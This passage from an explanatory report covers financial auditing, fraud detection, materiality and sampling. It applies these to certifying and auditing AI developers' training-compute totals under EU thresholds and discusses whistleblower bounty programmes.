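Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that many of the newly exempt companies are neither small nor new to regulation. GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. Its auditor already reports on its controls, so the company has shown that it can meet the requirement without a five-year wait. Georgiev also thinks that the share of the total market is the wrong measure, because disclosure law protects people who buy shares in a particular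 company. That criticism is fair, since someone who has put her savings into one exempt company gains nothing from auditors' work at companies that are still covered.

The Center for Audit Quality's response, *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, links effective controls to investors' trust. The Center represents the audit profession, which would lose the fees. Other comments were divided over the $2 billion threshold, the five-year wait and the wider exemption, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The SEC has not yet finalized the proposal. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 and doubts that all of the SEC's current reforms will survive a change of president.

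The five-year wait looks like the weakest part of the plan. The cost of an audit relative to the size of the company is at least an argument for a high threshold, but it doesn't apply to GE Vernova.

### Certifying a compute total

An AI developer's chief executive could sign a version of the section 302 certificate for the invented run of 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. She would certify four things:

1. She has reviewed the calculation and its assumptions, including the 40 percent utilisation.
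2. As far as she knows, the total includes the main run, all fine-tuning and any synthetic data that the rules count. An attached list gives every job the company left out, with the reason.
3. She is responsible for the controls that bring this information to her, and the company tested them within the past 90 days.
4. She has told the auditor about every serious weakness she knows of in those controls, and about any fraud by the people who keep the logs.

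The attached list is the most useful part. With it, if an engineer labels a fine-tuning run a failed experiment, the company can leave the run out only by giving a false reason in writing.

An auditor would then test the controls behind the certificate. One control is job registration, under which the scheduler refuses any job without a named model and purpose. The auditor could test its design by asking an engineer to start a small job without registering it. The auditor could test its operation by picking hours when the chips were busy and looking for the matching entries in the register.

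Another control is to check the logs against the bills each month, much as the furniture maker checks invoices against deliveries. The invented run used 16,000 chips for 1,560 hours, or about 25 million chip-hours. If the data centre's owner billed the developer for 27.5 million, the extra 2.5 million chip-hours might be idle time. They could also have been used for unreported training, which would amount to about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP at the speed of the main run.

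If nobody at the company investigates gaps like that, the control has failed, but how serious the failure is depends on the reported total. The missing compute would not change any legal duty for the invented model, but it could raise another developer's reported total from 8×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵, above the EU threshold. In the second case, the auditor should call the failure a material weakness, even if the chips later turn out to have been idle.

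AI laws already punish some false statements. The European Commission's fines cover incorrect information given in response to a formal request. Illinois bans false statements, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, but the ban may not cover a compute figure.

These penalties fall on the developer. Lawmakers could copy section 906 and make the executive personally liable, which would probably worry her more than a $1 million fine on a company with billions in revenue. But she could defend herself by showing that she believed the number her staff gave her. The third point of the certificate makes that defence harder, because she would also have certified the controls meant to ensure she learned of any error in it.

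## Why do financial audits miss fraud?

An auditor who approves false accounts can argue, as a deceived executive can, that the documents looked genuine. American auditors must plan their work to get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. But the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the standard on fraud, states that even a properly planned audit may miss such a misstatement. Many investors expect more, and accountants call the difference the expectation gap.

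### What an auditor must do about fraud

A company's managers are mainly responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor has to work out where fraud could make the accounts materially wrong, and then look there. People who commit fraud usually have pressure to cheat, an opportunity, and a way to justify it to themselves. For example, a sales director who will lose her bonus and can edit the delivery records has both the pressure and the opportunity.

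If the risk of fraud seems high, the auditor can count stock on an unexpected day, telephone customers as well as writing to them, or compare profits by branch and month. At a warehouse, the auditor might open boxes and check that the stacks aren't hollow. In every audit, the auditor must also search the books for suspicious entries, because managers can override their own controls.

Auditors are not trained to recognise forged documents, and the PCAOB does not expect them to be. Auditors can also be misled when several employees tell the same false story, or when a friendly customer confirms a sale that never happened.

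The SEC's 2022 statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* called it "deeply concerning" that some auditors stressed these limits by starting with what they were not responsible for, since this could make them less sceptical. New rules may not narrow the gap much. The American accountants' institute has adopted a standard with more specific steps on fraud, but it leaves the auditor's overall objective unchanged, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*.

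### Enron and the auditor's judgement

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In October 2001 it acknowledged an SEC inquiry into possible conflicts of interest in the partnerships, and by early December it was bankrupt.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen later said that Enron had withheld information about one partnership, but Andersen knew about others and had advised Enron on how to account for them. More documents would probably not have been enough to prevent the failure, because Andersen accepted accounting that it should have rejected.

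In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen risked losing both if it refused to approve Enron's accounts. Congress later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. That rule would have removed the $27 million, but Andersen would still have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees. Auditors in Gujarat similarly depended on fees from the polluters they audited.

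The fees gave Andersen a motive to be lenient but don't prove it was more lenient than its rivals. Studies comparing its clients with those of other large firms found no difference in audit quality. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and the conviction was later overturned.

### Wirecard and the missing bank balance

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported about €1.9 billion in bank accounts that a trustee supposedly held for it in Asia. In June 2020 it admitted that the money probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

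EY failed to get good evidence of Wirecard's cash. A bank balance should be one of the easier figures to check, because the bank keeps its own record. Yet for several years EY reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. Wirecard later claimed the money was at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and that documents showing otherwise were false.

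To confirm a bank balance properly, the auditor chooses the account, finds the bank's address independently, sends the request and receives the reply directly. If the client provides the address or delivers the request, it can write the reply itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that one company in 100 reports cash it doesn't have, and that 95 percent of those companies can produce a convincing bank statement. An auditor who sees a convincing statement should lower the estimated chance of fraud only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, because honest companies and most dishonest ones can produce one. If only 10 percent of the dishonest companies can fake a reply that comes straight from the bank, a satisfactory reply lowers the estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

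A bank's direct reply is still weak evidence if someone there is helping with the fraud. An auditor who suspects this can check with a second person at the bank, or ask the company to move some of the money. A new confirmation standard for American auditors covers cash as well as customers' debts, and applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

### How much fraud stays hidden?

Enron and Wirecard collapsed, but a fraud at a company that survives may never come out. Auditors are not the main discoverers of the frauds that do, according to Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* To estimate how many remain hidden, the same three economists used Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from a simple relationship:

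share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

Researchers know how many companies were caught committing fraud, but not how likely a fraudulent company was to be caught. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, all of them had to find a new auditor, and journalists and short sellers were searching for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, looking at frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

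Suppose fraud was found at 3 percent of the former Andersen clients and 1 percent of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny of the former clients exposed every case among them, then ordinary scrutiny caught only one fraud in three.

The actual answer depends on what counts as fraud.

| Measure | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 29 percent |
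| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 34 percent |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits | 47 percent |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 52 percent |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because new auditors were best placed to find those problems. Together, these rows give a detection rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came out. Dividing that figure by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 percent for all such fraud, caught or not, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. Using the detection rate for lawsuits alone would give about 7 percent.

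One of the estimate's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, they would have had more fraud to find, and the method would exaggerate how much stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had probably faded, the two groups also had similar rates of newly discovered fraud.

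The assumption that every fraud at a former Andersen client came out is almost certainly false, because about a quarter of these clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. Any fraud that stayed hidden would make the true detection rate even lower, so 10 percent would be an underestimate.

An error in the other direction is also possible. A new auditor, afraid of approving the next Enron, might have demanded a restatement over a doubtful judgement it would normally have accepted. Investors might also have been quicker to sue a company that had once used Andersen. If so, some of the extra "fraud" came only from greater suspicion. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone meant to deceive.

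The figures cover American companies twenty years ago, before most of the post-Enron reforms could take effect. They are still the best available evidence that audits and other checks together miss more fraud than they find.

### What inspectors of auditors look for

The PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron, inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. In its 2025 inspection of Deloitte, it reviewed 64 audits. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 mainly for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. The inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most difficult part.

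The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is its rate of "Part I.A" deficiencies. An audit has one if the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Three of the 64 Deloitte audits had such a deficiency. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue. It had also tested too small a sample of sales at one business unit.

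A deficiency does not mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's papers and the company's public reports but have no direct access to its books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are right. None of the three Deloitte cases led to a restatement or a changed opinion. An audit can also pass inspection when the accounts are false. If a dishonest bank employee had confirmed Wirecard's balance, the auditor's file might have looked complete.

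The rate is also a poor estimate of how many audits are deficient overall, because inspectors seek out risky ones. The PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable between firms or years, since it changes the mix of audits it reviews. It does not publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm addresses them within 12 months.

The latest results appeared on 13 August 2026. The table is based on *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

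| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 percent | 14 percent | 5 percent |
| EY | 37 percent | 28 percent | 5 percent |
| PwC | 18 percent | 16 percent | 9 percent |
| KPMG | 26 percent | 20 percent | 13 percent |
| Grant Thornton | 54 percent | 48 percent | 33 percent |
| BDO | 86 percent | 60 percent | 34 percent |

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20 to 8 percent in one year. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Part of the fall may be a recovery from a few bad years, since the four firms' rate was 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

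### Better audits or gentler inspections?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, the inspectors' own organisation, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

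The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the pay of the board's chairman by 52 percent (Accounting Today, *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*). In August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The fall to 8 percent is too large to be chance, and the earlier trend would have led to 14 to 17 percent. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. A firm that challenged its draft report could have caused such a delay. The board published a staff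 study of the improvement with the previous year's reports, but not with these.

This evidence is circumstantial, and the post describes its explanation as speculative. The law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the published versions. A deficiency rate falls when auditors do better work or when inspectors are less strict. If many of the audits that passed inspection in 2025 later turn out to have covered false accounts, less strict inspection will look like the more likely explanation.

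Logothetis wants future inspections to focus less on individual audits and more on each firm's quality-control system, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Inspectors would also use the firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which he said could lead them to inspect more individual audits, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. That could direct inspectors to the right audits, since a firm knows its difficult clients, but it would also make them depend more on records written by the firms they inspect. A firm that rated a difficult client as low-risk might keep inspectors away from it, unless they still chose some audits at random.

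### Levels of assurance for AI audits

An AI audit could create the same expectation gap. If an auditor reports "no problems found" after three weeks of testing a model, a customer may assume the auditor also checked for hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state which of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it reached, so readers know what the auditor could have missed.

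| Level | Length | Rough cost | Would it find an unreported training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | No: the auditor largely accepts the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Not reliably: the auditor samples logs and assumes no active deception |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Yes, if the run is large and the compute accounting is good |
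| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, even if the run is fairly small |

The cost estimates are rough. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

Audits at AAL-1, AAL-2 and AAL-3 could all miss the 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning that the developer left out of its EU total. At AAL-1, the auditor would have little more than the company's description of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditor would see the company's chip allocation records, but the company could leave the fine-tuning cluster out of them. At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor compute continuously but might look only for runs above an agreed size. The fine-tuning used only about 520 chips, so it could fall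 below that size and still take the model over the EU threshold.

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out materially significant deception. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the company, inspect its sites at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Even they could miss a completely new method of evasion. This would probably be excessive for checking a compute total alone, and a regulator could instead ask for AAL-2 plus a complete list of the developer's clusters, confirmed by the companies that house or rent them out.

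### Who would check the AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a more modest step, a public register in which AI auditors would enrol with the state. A register lets the state identify auditors and strike them off, but someone still has to find out which ones do bad work.

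Oversight of auditors can encourage box-ticking. If inspectors grade an auditor's file, the auditor has a reason to spend time perfecting the file instead of questioning the client. An AI auditor might collect a signed statement from the head of training, a screenshot of the job scheduler and a completed checklist, and pass inspection without testing whether the logs were true. Brundage and colleagues also worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". In a young field, a checklist written for this year's training methods may also omit next year's.

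Auditors would have even less reason to ask awkward questions if nobody inspected them, so abolishing the inspections would not solve this. The overseer could instead repeat a small part of each audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It might pick one cluster, ask the data centre's owner how many chip-hours the developer used there, and compare the answer with the total in the auditor's file. The PCAOB can't do this with a company's bank balance, because it has no direct access to the company's records. A law that set up an AI overseer would have to give it the right to ask data centre owners for these figures.

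The reply would be less reliable if the data centre's owner held shares in the developer, as some cloud companies do. The overseer could then ask for the electricity bills as well. It should also publish how many audits it has repeated and how often the results differed, to help outsiders tell whether a falling deficiency rate came from better audits or more lenient inspections.

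## How much error is tolerable, and how many records must be checked?

An overseer that repeats part of an AI audit will rarely get exactly the auditor's number, because clocks differ, people round figures, and two careful people may count a crashed job differently. The overseer therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference matters. It also has to decide how many records to check, because a developer's logs may contain millions of entries. Accountants and emissions verifiers have long had to make the same decisions.

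### When a small error matters

An error is material if it would change the decision of someone relying on the report. As a rule of thumb, many accountants treat errors below 5 percent of a figure, often the year's profit, as immaterial. Managers sometimes argue that larger errors are immaterial too, for example because profits were unusually low that year.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying on any percentage alone. It describes a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4 percent, or two cents a share. The managers and the auditor want to leave the accounts as they are because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The SEC's staff accept the 5 percent test as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances.

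In that example, the company must have earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the error would have made it look as if the company had beaten their forecast when it had missed it. A small error can also make a loss look like a profit, earn managers a bonus, or hide a breach of a loan agreement or a regulation.

How much error is tolerable also depends on the kind of figure. A 2 percent error in a company's cash balance needs explaining because cash can be counted to the cent, but an estimate of how many customers will never pay could easily be off by 2 percent even after careful work. A company also can't excuse a material overstatement of its sales by pointing out that it overstated its costs by the same amount and so reported the correct profit.

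The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a binding rule. Experts who discussed it 25 years later saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

EU law sets the materiality level for the carbon market as a percentage of reported emissions. Under the European Commission's verification rules, the level is 5 percent for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and 2 percent for larger ones. The coal plant in the earlier example emits 237,500 tonnes, so its level is 11,875 tonnes. A plant that emits 5 million tonnes has a stricter percentage but a higher level in tonnes, at 100,000.

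The coal plant's laboratory error, which saved it 4,750 allowances, would therefore be below the level. The operator would still have to correct the error if the verifier found it, but the verifier also uses the level to help decide how thoroughly to check.

EU verifiers also distinguish a misstatement from a meter's ordinary imprecision. Two installations may get slightly different results when one pipes carbon dioxide to the other and both measure it. Under the current rules on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, the verifier checks whether the two measurement systems' uncertainty can explain the difference. If it can, both installations should report the average. If it can't, the verifier checks whether the installations adjusted their figures conservatively and whether the authorities approved the adjustment.

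### How many records to check

Suppose 1 percent of a firm's records are false and an auditor examines some at random. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being a true record, so the chance that *n* picks all miss the false ones is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor has to bring that down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 299

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If all 299 records are true, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the whole set is false. A set of 100,000 records could still contain hundreds of false ones.

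The number hardly depends on the size of the set, and 299 checks would do for ten million records. It depends heavily on how rare the false records are. Suppose only 10 of 100,000 are false. If the auditor checks *n* records, each false one has a chance of *n* ÷ 100,000 of being among them. The chance of missing all ten is about (1 − n ÷ 100,000)¹⁰, and setting that to 5 percent gives:

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 25,900

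| False records among 100,000 | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Random checks can show with little effort that false records are not common, but they are likely to miss a single lie. EU verifiers must therefore also look for outliers, gaps and odd trends, and compare the operator's data with outside sources.

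A verifier who has other evidence can check fewer records. The rules on EUR-Lex require verifiers to consider the risk of error, the materiality level, their earlier analysis and how much each item contributes to the total. In the opening audit-risk example, the firm's controls caught 60 percent of misstatements, so the verifier's own tests could miss one in four. With that allowance, the verifier would need ln(0.25) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 138 checks, to find at least one false record if 1 percent were false. If the controls caught nothing, the tests could miss only one in ten, and the verifier would need about 230 checks.

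An auditor who finds one false record among 299 can no longer say that the rate of false records is below 1 percent, because the result is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6 percent. To allow for one false record and still conclude that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would have to check about 470 records.

Checking 299 records and allowing no errors can also fail firms whose error rate is tolerable. If 0.5 percent of a firm's records are wrong, half the tolerable rate, the sample still has a 78 percent chance of including at least one wrong record. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer to such firms but costs more to check.

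### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

If an auditor draws invoices at random, a $50 invoice is as likely to come up as one for $500,000. Monetary-unit sampling avoids this by drawing dollars instead of invoices. The auditor numbers every dollar across all the invoices, picks some of the numbers, and examines the invoices that contain those dollars. An invoice for $600,000 is then 60 times as likely to come up as one for $10,000.

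The furniture maker in the earlier example bought $120 million of supplies a year, and an error of $2 million would matter to its investors. If $2 million of the purchases are fictitious, one dollar in 60 is false:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/60) ≈ 179

In practice, an auditor might start at a random dollar and select every 666,667th dollar after that, making 180 selections. Every invoice larger than $666,667 is certain to be selected.

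Many invoices are only partly wrong. Suppose one of the 180 picks leads to an invoice that the company recorded at $10,000 instead of $8,000, so 20 percent of the recorded amount is false. Each pick stands for $666,667 of purchases, so the auditor would estimate that the year's purchases were overstated by 20 percent of that, or about $133,000. The auditor would then probably check more invoices, because 180 was enough only if every invoice was right.

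The method works best when the suspected error is that figures are too high. If a company records an invoice at a tenth of its real value, the invoice has only a tenth of its proper chance of being drawn, and an invoice missing from the records can't be drawn at all.

### Why a tolerance suits mistakes but not lies

Honest mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a total has ten equal parts, each typically 30 percent too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by 30 ÷ √10, or about 9.5 percent. But if a manager deliberately understates every part by 30 percent, the total will be 30 percent too low.

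A dishonest manager who knows that the auditor ignores errors below 5 percent can also safely misstate a figure by 4.9 percent. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling. He gave their excuse as "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial," according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

The SEC's staff wrote their bulletin in response, arguing that managers who falsify a small figure to shape their reported profits presumably think investors will care about it. That intention is evidence that the error may be material, though it doesn't make the error material by itself. American law also requires listed companies to keep reasonably accurate books, so a deliberate false entry can be illegal even if it is too small to affect investors. An auditor who finds an illegal act must make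 sure the company's audit committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

A verifier can therefore treat two errors of the same size very differently. If a clerk misread a meter and the total is 2 percent too low, the firm can correct it and the audit can go on. If someone forged the reading, the verifier has to doubt the firm's other records too, as the FDA does with a drugmaker's other applications. Sampling formulas are then less useful, because they assume false records are no harder to recognise than any others.

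The direction of several errors can suggest whether they were deliberate. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, five of them will all favour the firm only one time in 32. Five errors in the firm's favour are therefore a good reason to ask questions, though a badly adjusted instrument could produce the same pattern.

### Sampling chip-hours

An auditor of an AI developer could draw chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. Suppose the developer's logs for the year cover 100 million chip-hours. They include a training run of 5 million chip-hours that the developer has labelled a failed experiment. Each random pick has a 5 percent chance of landing in that run:

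n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 59

Sampling jobs at random would work far less well than sampling chip-hours. If the log lists 20,000 jobs and only one has a false label, 59 random jobs would include it 0.3 percent of the time. The auditor would need to check 19,000 jobs for a 95 percent chance of finding it. When the auditor samples chip-hours, the developer also gains little by splitting the run into a hundred smaller jobs, because together they still use 5 percent of the chip-hours.

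Smaller runs take more picks to find. In an earlier example, a fine-tuning run of 10²⁴ FLOP put one developer over the EU threshold. That run would use about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.7 percent of this log, so the auditor would need about 430 picks to have a 95 percent chance of selecting it.

These figures hold only if the developer logged the run, because an auditor cannot sample an hour that is missing from the log. The auditor must also recognise the false label, which would require finding out what data the job used and whether the released model contains the job's results.

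Suppose the auditor recognises a false label only half the time. If each examination succeeds or fails independently, the auditor needs about 119 picks instead of 59. But the examinations may not be independent. If the developer has forged one convincing set of notes for the whole run, every pick will lead the auditor to the same notes, and extra picks won't help.

### The EU's 30 percent margin

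The European Commission allows compute estimates a margin of "30% of the reported estimate" because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete.

If a provider reports 8×10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could therefore be as high as:

8×10²⁴ × 1.3 = 1.04×10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU threshold, although the estimate meets the Commission's standard. Dividing 10²⁵ by 1.3 gives about 7.7×10²⁴, so a model with a reported total between that figure and the threshold could actually be over the threshold. If the margin were a share of the true total instead, this range would start at 7×10²⁴. A model with a reported total above the threshold, up to about 1.4×10²⁵, could actually be below it.

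A developer with complete records should usually be able to keep the error in its compute estimate below 30 percent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares two calculations for Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta. The simple formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06×10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent.

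Estimates can be much less accurate when someone has to guess an input. Utilisation in language-model training, for example, typically ranges from 20 to 60 percent. Estimates from the hardware and architecture methods can also differ by up to a factor of two. Because both methods approximate the number of operations, Erben and colleagues suggest allowing some margin of error.

They also recommend that providers send a first notification before training and a more detailed one afterwards. The Commission could then accept a 30 percent margin for the forecast and a smaller one for the final figure. With a margin of 10 percent, the doubtful range would start at 9.1×10²⁴.

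The 30 percent is an allowance for imprecision, not a materiality level. The SEC's staff ask whether an error affects a company's compliance with regulations, which is probably the best test for a compute total too. An understatement of 2 percent is material if it makes a model over the threshold appear to be under it. But the invented run of 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP would carry the same EU duties unless the true total were at least 72 percent lower.

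An auditor can use this test to decide how many chip-hours to check. Suppose the developer has the same log of 100 million chip-hours and may have labelled some training as failed experiments. The table shows how much hidden training would put the model over the threshold, and how many random picks would give a 95 percent chance of finding that much. It assumes all the chips work at the same speed as in the invented run.

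| Reported total | Hidden training that would matter, as a share of the report | Random chip-hours to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁴ FLOP | 100 percent | 85 |
| 7.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 30 percent | About 190 |
| 9×10²⁴ FLOP | 11 percent | 430 |
| 9.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 2 percent | About 2,160 |

For the last model, it might be cheaper to recalculate the whole total, or for the developer to accept the duties that apply to models above the threshold.

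Small omissions can also add up. Suppose a developer reports 9×10²⁴ FLOP for its main run and then fine-tunes the model three times, using 4×10²³ FLOP each time. Each addition is less than 5 percent of the main run, so a developer that applied the accountants' rule of thumb to each one would leave out all three, even though they bring the true total to 1.02×10²⁵ FLOP.

Comparing the two estimation methods is too coarse a test for cases like these. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A provider whose estimates were 8×10²⁴ and 2×10²⁵ would pass, although only the first is below the threshold. They also point out that the comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting, since the provider supplies the information for both estimates.

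An error in one company's total can change another company's duties. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer reports 9×10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 3×10²⁴, and a company that fine-tunes the model with 3.3×10²⁴ takes on a provider's duties. If the original total was actually 1.1×10²⁵, the threshold is about 3.7×10²⁴, and the second company has no such duties.

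### Reports just below the threshold

In Gujarat, auditors' false readings bunched just below the pollution limit, and a regulator could look for the same pattern in compute totals. Suppose 100 models have totals between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. About 11 of them should fall between 7.7×10²⁴ and the 10²⁵ threshold. If the regulator found 25 there, chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

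A developer may lawfully plan a run of 9×10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the extra duties, so bunching doesn't prove that anyone lied. Someone would have to recalculate the totals from the raw logs to find out whether anyone did, but the regulator can use bunching to decide which totals to recalculate first.

The European Commission may not see such a pattern, because providers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold. But its AI Office can request technical documentation, which covers computing resources. The AI Office could ask every provider for its compute total and margin of error, and ask for logs wherever the total plus the margin exceeds the threshold.

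A provider that reported 8×10²⁴ FLOP with a 10 percent margin would then have an upper limit of 8.8×10²⁴ and would not have to send its logs. With a 30 percent margin, it would have to send them. Providers would have a reason to measure carefully, but also to overstate their precision, so the AI Office would need to check some claimed margins at random. The exemption for some open-source models would also leave gaps.

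Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they expect the current one to capture too many models. With a 30 percent margin, the doubtful range would start at 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP. Fewer developers can afford runs of that size, so the AI Office could examine each of their totals more closely.

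## Do paid whistleblowers expose false records?

A random sample of a developer's logs can't include a job that the developer left out, but the engineer who ran the job knows it happened. Most whistleblower laws only forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. Under some American laws, the government also pays these people a bounty, usually a share of the penalties it collects. A bounty is meant to deter fraud by raising the chance of detection. Doubling that chance halves the fine needed to make a fraud unprofitable.

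### Three American programmes

The SEC pays whistleblowers whose tips lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they must come forward before the agency asks them about the matter, and their information must come from their own knowledge or analysis. Compliance staff and internal auditors usually also have to report inside the company and wait 120 days before they can qualify.

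The False Claims Act covers fraud against the federal government and lets a private person sue on its behalf. Judge Willett's opinion in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson versus Ventavia Research Group* (2026) sets out the steps. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so only the government sees it at first. The government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the suit. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue the suit alone. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Dinesh Thakur received his share of the Ranbaxy settlement under this Act.

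Congress created the vehicle-safety programme in 2015, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs it. The agency made its first award in 2021, of more than $24 million, to a former Hyundai employee who had reported engine defects. The programme covers only faults and violations likely to cause death or serious injury, so a Volkswagen engineer who exposed the defeat device would probably have earned nothing from it.

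| | SEC | False Claims Act | Vehicle safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Almost anyone with original information | Almost anyone, but only the first to file | Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers |
| Internal report first? | Optional, but can raise the award | Optional | Normally required, unless the person reasonably fears retaliation |
| Reward | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected | 15 to 25 percent if the government takes over, 25 to 30 percent if not | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if the agency chooses to pay |
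| Anonymity | Possible through a lawyer until the agency pays | Usually ends when the court unseals the suit | The agency keeps the name confidential, with exceptions |
| Remedy for retaliation | Reinstatement and double back pay, for people who reported to the SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay | Reinstatement and back pay, through the Labor Department |

### A worked award

Suppose an accountant tells the SEC that a furniture maker has invented sales, and the agency collects $12 million. Her award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Because the maximum is below $5 million, the SEC presumes that she should get the full $3.6 million, unless she took part in the fraud, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with the company's internal reporting. She could also get less if she gave the investigators little help.

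If the SEC collected $40 million, her award would be between $4 million and $12 million, and the presumption would not apply. The agency would then weigh how important her information was and how much she helped. If the sanctions came to $900,000, she would get nothing.

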